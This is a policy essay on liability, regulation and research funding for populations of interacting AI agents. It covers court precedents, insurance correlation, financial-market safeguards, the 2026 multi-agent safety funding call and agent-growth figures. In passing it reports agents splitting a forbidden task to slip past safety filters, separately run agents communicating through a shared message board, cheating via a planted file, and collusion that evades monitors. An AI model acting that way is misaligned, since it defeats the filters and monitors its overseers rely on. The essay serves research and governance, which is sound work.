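In the card outage, every action was intended, but the combined result was not. Firm C, for example, wanted idle servers switched off, and its agent switched one off. A shop suing the laboratories would have to persuade a court that an ordinary action counts as unintended if it has an unintended effect. Even then, the court would have to divide $3 million among three laboratories, none of which chose the agents' rules. The laboratories might reasonably argue that firm A should have limited how often its agent could resend a payment.

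Lori Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Like SAFE AI, it focuses on the developer. This is reasonable because a laboratory can improve a model for all its users and can usually afford to pay damages. For group failures, however, the companies that connect the agents can often take the cheapest precaution.

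Applied to the outage, the instruments compare as follows. The FRONTIER row uses the July text.

| Instrument | Who must test? | Who must report the outage? | Who must pay the shops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The laboratories, for their own models; nobody has to test the three agents together | Probably nobody, though firm A may have to under financial rules | The Act leaves compensation to other laws |
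| White House accord | Auditors check the signatories' controls | The announced deadlines do not deal with this | The same |
| FRONTIER | The laboratories and their independent assessors | Nobody, because it is not a critical safety incident | Nobody; the bill provides for penalties, not compensation |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations, for each model | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators, for each model | Perhaps the laboratories, if it counts as an incident | Perhaps the laboratories, if it counts as an unintended action |

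### The case for adapting existing law

Supporters of existing law can reply that it may already cover what AI legislation leaves out. Every agent in the example has an owner, and courts have long dealt with harm from several sources.

Following their own rules would not protect the firms. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for the loss of two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court said that an entire industry can be careless. By the same reasoning, a court could find that any sensible company limits how often its agent resends a payment.

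Courts can also help victims who can't prove which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose it was, so California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that he was not the cause. Shops with three conflicting sets of logs might ask for similar treatment. But both hunters had been careless, so the rule would not help a shop that couldn't show that the firms had been careless too.

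EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but they don't need to prove carelessness. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and its ability to keep learning after sale. These two factors correspond closely to interaction and drift. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

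The directive would still not help the shops, because it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged private property and lost personal data, not businesses for lost sales. American courts also often reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses. The shops' best claim is probably under their contract with firm A, but technology contracts often cap damages at a small multiple of the fees. Firm A could then try to recover its payments from firm B, and firm B from firm C. The law would offer much more to someone injured because of the outage. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue for carelessness involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

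Insurance could compensate the shops quickly and leave the insurers to argue about fault. An insurer could also charge less to companies that test their agents together or keep reliable logs. The difficulty is that copies of the same model may fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers n = 1,000 companies, each with a chance p of 1 per cent of making a claim in a year. It expects 10 claims, and the standard deviation is

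√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between any two companies' claims. If the claims are independent, this is about 3, so a year with 30 claims would be extraordinary. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is about 32, and the insurer needs far larger reserves for the same average loss. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers that use them will not be there to pay the shops or to reward better testing.

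Competition law covers a different kind of group harm. If firms A, B and C agreed to raise their fees, using agents to do it would be no defence. But American and EU cartel law both require some form of agreement or coordination. Agents that separately learn to match one another's high prices, without communicating, may break no law even though customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. Legislators could focus on effects rather than agreement, as the simulated regulator tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did, but they would have to avoid punishing firms that charge similar prices because their costs are similar.

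One advantage of adapting these laws is that they apply to everyone, including companies that never trained a model. Courts can also learn from actual failures, while a legislature writing in 2026 has to guess which failures will matter. The approach works best when a firm could have taken a cheap precaution and the victim can identify that firm.

### The case for duties aimed at populations

It works less well when only a joint test would have revealed the problem. Suppose the chance of the outage is 10 per cent a year, so the expected loss is $300,000. A test of the three agents together would cost $150,000 and would find the loop in time. The test is clearly worth buying. But if the law divides losses equally among the firms, each expects to pay only $100,000 and none will buy the test alone. In general, a firm that can expect to bear an equal share will pay for the test itself only if

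c < pL / n,

where c is the cost of the test, p the chance of the harm, L the loss and n the number of firms. With 100 firms, each would spend less than $3,000.

Three firms that know one another can solve this by contributing $50,000 each. In a large open population, a firm may not know whose agents its own will meet. Making any one firm liable for the whole loss would give it a stronger reason to test, but victims would tend to sue whichever firm was easiest to find and could afford to pay. That would discourage firms from giving their agents traceable IDs, unless other firms refused to deal with agents without them.

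Financial regulation offers a possible model for governing populations of AI agents. Trading programs with thousands of different owners interact at great speed, and after the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators added safeguards to the market itself rather than relying on making each program safe. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since 2018, trading venues must provide environments in which members can test their programs, so that these cannot "create or contribute to disorderly trading conditions". Venues must also be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one and who is responsible, and to halt trading when prices move sharply. American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses and ordered a consolidated record of trades across exchanges.

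These rules cover identification, evaluation and monitoring for a population with many owners. The law has therefore attempted this before, though trading programs do a much narrower job than AI agents and are easier to test. The rules put the duty on whoever runs the place where the programs meet. In the card outage, that might be firm B. A law could require firm B to offer a test environment, record which agent took each action and pause automatic changes when several agents react to one another too quickly. The law could also require firms A and C to use the test environment before connecting their agents.

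A small network might not be able to afford the realistic test environment such duties would require, and a large one could use the rules to keep out competitors' agents. The duties could also be premature. Nobody yet has a validated test for the many ways general-purpose agents can interact, so a legal duty to test them might produce certificates that mean very little. Legislators could sensibly start by requiring records and incident reports, which would be useful under any later law, and add testing duties once validated tests exist.

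The technique also depends on an intermediary. A regulator can license a stock exchange, a marketplace or a payment network. If agents find one another through a shared package store, as they did in July, the store's operator may not know that it is hosting a population. If they deal directly over the open internet, there is no operator, and the law can apply only to the agents' owners, if anyone can identify them.

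## The 2026 research funding call and the pace of deployment

A legal duty to test agent populations would need tests that work. The main organised attempt to develop them is a research funding call worth up to $10 million, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2026. The other funders are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The funded projects will last one or two years, and many people expect agents to become widespread before they finish.

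### What the money is for

Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four areas. Testbeds come first, because without them researchers can't easily compare results from the other three. The best models are expensive to run in large numbers, so the funders suggest using smaller models trained to imitate them. But a model that imitates a single agent well may not reproduce how a group behaves. Flint and colleagues found that the group size at which a convention became certain varied enormously with the model and the words, so smaller models might answer individual questions correctly and still reach that point at the wrong group size.

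The science of agent networks is about predicting how a group's abilities and failures change with its size, the variety of its agents and the connections between them. The funders also want a usable definition of when a group acts as a single agent with its own goals, since some existing definitions require more observations and experiments than anyone could carry out. A more immediate aim is to test for dangerous behaviour that only a group is capable of, such as splitting a forbidden task into pieces that each pass a safety filter.

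The funders want researchers working on agent infrastructure to stress-test existing protocols instead of inventing rivals, because companies rarely abandon a protocol once it is widely used. Agents also raise problems that don't arise in identity systems for humans. For example, an agent identity system needs a rule for whether a copy of an agent loses access when the owner cancels the original's ID.

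Oversight and control covers ways to detect collusion, trace failures and intervene when a monitor can see only part of the population. Possible tools include limits on how quickly agents may act and rules on what information each one receives.

The funders won't support methods that need one party to control every agent. This directs the money to managing agents that no single party controls, which is the problem companies have least reason to solve. The July incident showed, however, that a company can also fail to control its own fleet. The funders also exclude work with no technical element, so the call addresses the testing and security claims much more than the governance claim.

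"Toy systems" are also out of scope unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. That could rule out experiments like the naming game, in which a group developed a bias that its members did not show before they interacted. The exclusion is reasonable for a call about deployed agents, but other funders should keep paying for simple experiments because they are cheap and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times.

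### How far $10 million goes

Applicants could request up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. Universities and non-profits worldwide could apply, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's page on *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Companies could join as partners but not lead, and independent researchers needed a non-profit to manage the money. Applications closed on 8 August. Google DeepMind expected the funders to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but the funders do not appear to have done so by 5 December.

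Schmidt Sciences, which runs the call, pays for longer projects in yearly instalments and does not guarantee the later ones. This makes it easier to stop a project that new developments have made outdated, but harder for a university to hire someone for two years. Schmidt Sciences can pay more in advance where an institution's rules require it.

The full $10 million would cover ten grants of $1 million, the largest size, or 33 grants of $300,000. That is not much for this kind of research. Wijk and colleagues used an estimated $400,000 of computing to study a single incident, which is more than a grant in the lower tier. A $1 million grant over two years comes to about $42,000 a month for staff and computing, roughly four times the monthly cost of the AI Village at its smaller size. Most grant holders probably could not run hundreds of top models for weeks unless an AI company donated the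 computing power.

### ARIA's arena

ARIA also has a much larger programme of its own, *Scaling Trust*, with a budget of nearly £50 million. It aims to let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The programme funds open-source tools, fundamental research and an "Arena", a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses.

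Unlike Emergence World and the AI Village, the Arena could bring together several parties that control their own agents and have real reasons to exploit one another. It would be most useful to researchers if ARIA collected the teams' private logs as well as the Arena's own records. Competitors may resist sharing their logs. A contest with a prize pool of several million pounds also may not resemble ordinary business. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

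ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, including one on designing protocols for agents automatically and another on embedding watermarks in robots' movements. The fundamental research track has started with only two teams. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) had planned for three research centres and 4 to 12 other teams, with grants of £100,000 to £3 million lasting 3 to 18 months. ARIA calls the first cohort a starting point and is still accepting applications. But the slow start may be due more to a shortage of suitable researchers than to a lack of money.

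### What the Singapore Consensus adds

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) helps to show where funding is most needed. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and includes a section on infrastructure and institutions for agents.

The contributors find that developers agree most on attribution, which they increasingly handle with credentials made for agents. But some popular agent systems ignore the website files that specify what automated visitors may access. Protocols for agents to communicate and pay one another are emerging. Methods for detecting and remedying harm are less mature, because most monitoring tools work only inside one company's system. In the earlier cases, too, identification was generally further along than monitoring across systems with different owners.

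Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that research alone will close the gap. Agent providers may not adopt common standards, and many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with methods that already existed. In their companion report on managing the risks of agents, they also write that no single party can contain failures that spread across many deployments, but they cite the funding call for this, so the two documents are not independent evidence of this claim.

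### Counting agents

Whether deployment will outpace this research depends partly on how many agents there are, and the best measurements count something else. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 76 per cent of these, compared with 8 per cent a year earlier. The total was nearly 25 times January's, so it doubled about every two months:

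9 / log₂(25) ≈ 1.9.

That is extremely fast growth, but it is on one platform, which may have taken customers from others. Tokens also measure work rather than the number of agents. If an operator gives the same hundred agents tasks ten times as long, token use may rise tenfold with no new agents.

Counts of users have a similar limitation, because one user might run a single agent or fifty. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's platform grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September to 1.54 million about six weeks later. People's Daily Online's *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026) reports more than 4.95 million agents in operation. Such a total depends heavily on what counts as an agent and whether an idle one is "in operation". For example, researchers found that only about 30,000 of Moltbook's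 2.9 million registered agents posted regularly.

Other large numbers are projections. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this estimate of capacity on expected shipments of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and note that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware's use. Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents, forecasts that millions of agents from different organisations will "soon" interact.

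Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many agents deal with agents belonging to someone else. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that most current cases involve a single principal, and Gradient Institute heard much the same from the companies it consulted. The figure of 30,000 regular posters on Moltbook may be the best public measurement of a population with many owners, but it covers only one website, and humans may have written some of the posts.

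*Who's counting the agent army?* (Wong, 2026), a trade-press column, says that the number of agents is growing faster than the controls to manage them. The figures make this plausible for agents in general, but they do not measure how quickly dealings between different owners' agents are growing, which is the type of deployment the funding call is about. Marketplaces and payment networks could help by publishing the share of transactions in which both sides used an agent.

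### A hundredfold in two years

The abilities of individual agents are easier to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and look for the point at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued throughout a two-year grant, there would be 24/3.6, or about 6.7, doublings:

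2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100.

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time human work. On the same trend, task length roughly tripled between the call's announcement on 11 June and 5 December, before the funders had announced any awards. The increase depends heavily on the doubling time, but even a slower doubling every six months would produce a 16-fold increase over two years.

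The calculation does not predict how many agents there will be. Task length measures what one agent can do, while the number of agents depends on chips, prices, demand and what owners allow. The number could even fall as agents become more capable, if one could finish a project that now takes ten. The calculation also does not predict how long agents will run, because an agent may need much less time than a person for the same task.

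Longer tasks still matter for research on populations because they give agents more chances to rewrite their memories and meet other agents, so an old test may miss important behaviour. Findings about particular models will date quickly, and Vaid's cheating rates for GPT-5.6 Luna may soon be of mostly historical interest. But the method of planting a cheat in a shared file will work on Luna's successors, and a developer could repeat it before each release. A two-year project is therefore a better investment if it produces a test that others can rerun than if it produces only measurements.

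METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and progress on other kinds of tasks is less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI can probably help researchers write a testbed's code but not yet decide what the testbed should measure. If that continues, the agents under test will improve faster than AI's ability to help design the tests.

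### Fund and build faster

Funders could respond by spending more money sooner. ARIA already awards grants quarterly and accepts projects as short as three months, which suits a fast-moving field better than a single annual call. A larger budget would also pay for the repeated runs that the simulated-town experiments lacked.

Supporters of this response would have to show that a lack of money is holding the research back. ARIA's two theory teams suggest that expertise may be scarce too, and a grant cannot make a company share its logs. Supporters would also have to show that companies use the results. OpenAI's responders already knew in June that agents were sharing a message board, so a better detector might only have confirmed what they knew.

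Before spending much more, funders could check this by giving a few developers a simple population-level test, such as Vaid's, and seeing whether any of them delays or changes a release because of the result.

### Limit the size of groups

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) proposes outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues that agents need human oversight and that people can oversee only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". The number of possible pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n agents, gives a sense of the difficulty. Ten agents have 45 pairs, and the 1,200 agents on July's message boards had about 719,000.

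The main attraction of a limit is that it would not have to wait for a science of agent networks. Some limits already exist. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus says that Anthropic's system for managing agents caps how many can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work. Such caps can contain the damage from one company's fleet.

A cap of ten agents, though, looks both too loose and too strict as a general law. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of nine agents, which the cap would allow, caught far fewer sepsis cases than single agents running on the same model. Davenport reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The cap would have forbidden this work, although OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had drawn on the private data of a researcher close to a solution.

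It is also hard to define a group. OpenAI meant July's agents to work separately, so it nominally had many groups of one until the agents found a way to communicate. A thousand owners with one agent each would also comply with the law, even if all their agents met in the same marketplace. A cap on the number of agents in the marketplace would cover them, but its operator would have to decide which agents to admit.

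Davenport would therefore have to show that risk rises sharply at some size, that regulators can count the agents that matter, and that people oversee small groups well. The experiments described earlier do not point to one safe size. The evidence on human oversight is also mixed, since people at OpenAI saw the June alert and let the test continue. A narrower rule might be easier to defend, such as requiring a developer to prove that its separate test runs cannot exchange messages before it starts more than a hundred of them.

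### Expect organisations to set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. Their argument is about AI in general, but it also applies to the timing problem. If a company needs years to rewrite its contracts, train its staff and get its insurer's approval, a hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete won't produce a hundredfold increase in the number of agents dealing with other companies. Researchers would then have more time than METR's trend suggests.

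Some evidence supports this. Most of the companies Gradient Institute consulted kept their agents in-house or close to it, and Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption. But those obstacles hardly apply to individuals. Moltbook became popular within days without any company having to reorganise. The obstacles also apply less to AI laboratories, which use their most capable models internally before anyone else does. Caution may not protect even the sectors with most to lose. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that the use of AI in US critical infrastructure is already growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

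Slow organisations are also slow to adopt safeguards. If a bank takes three years to let its agents trade with outsiders and four to learn to monitor them, the delay has not made it safer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy time, but they want institutions to change rather than simply wait, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Relying on their view here would require evidence that organisational delays hold back risky connections between agents more than they hold back the means to monitor and stop them. Researchers could begin by asking companies when their agents first dealt with another company's agents, and when the companies first tested what would happen if those agents misbehaved.
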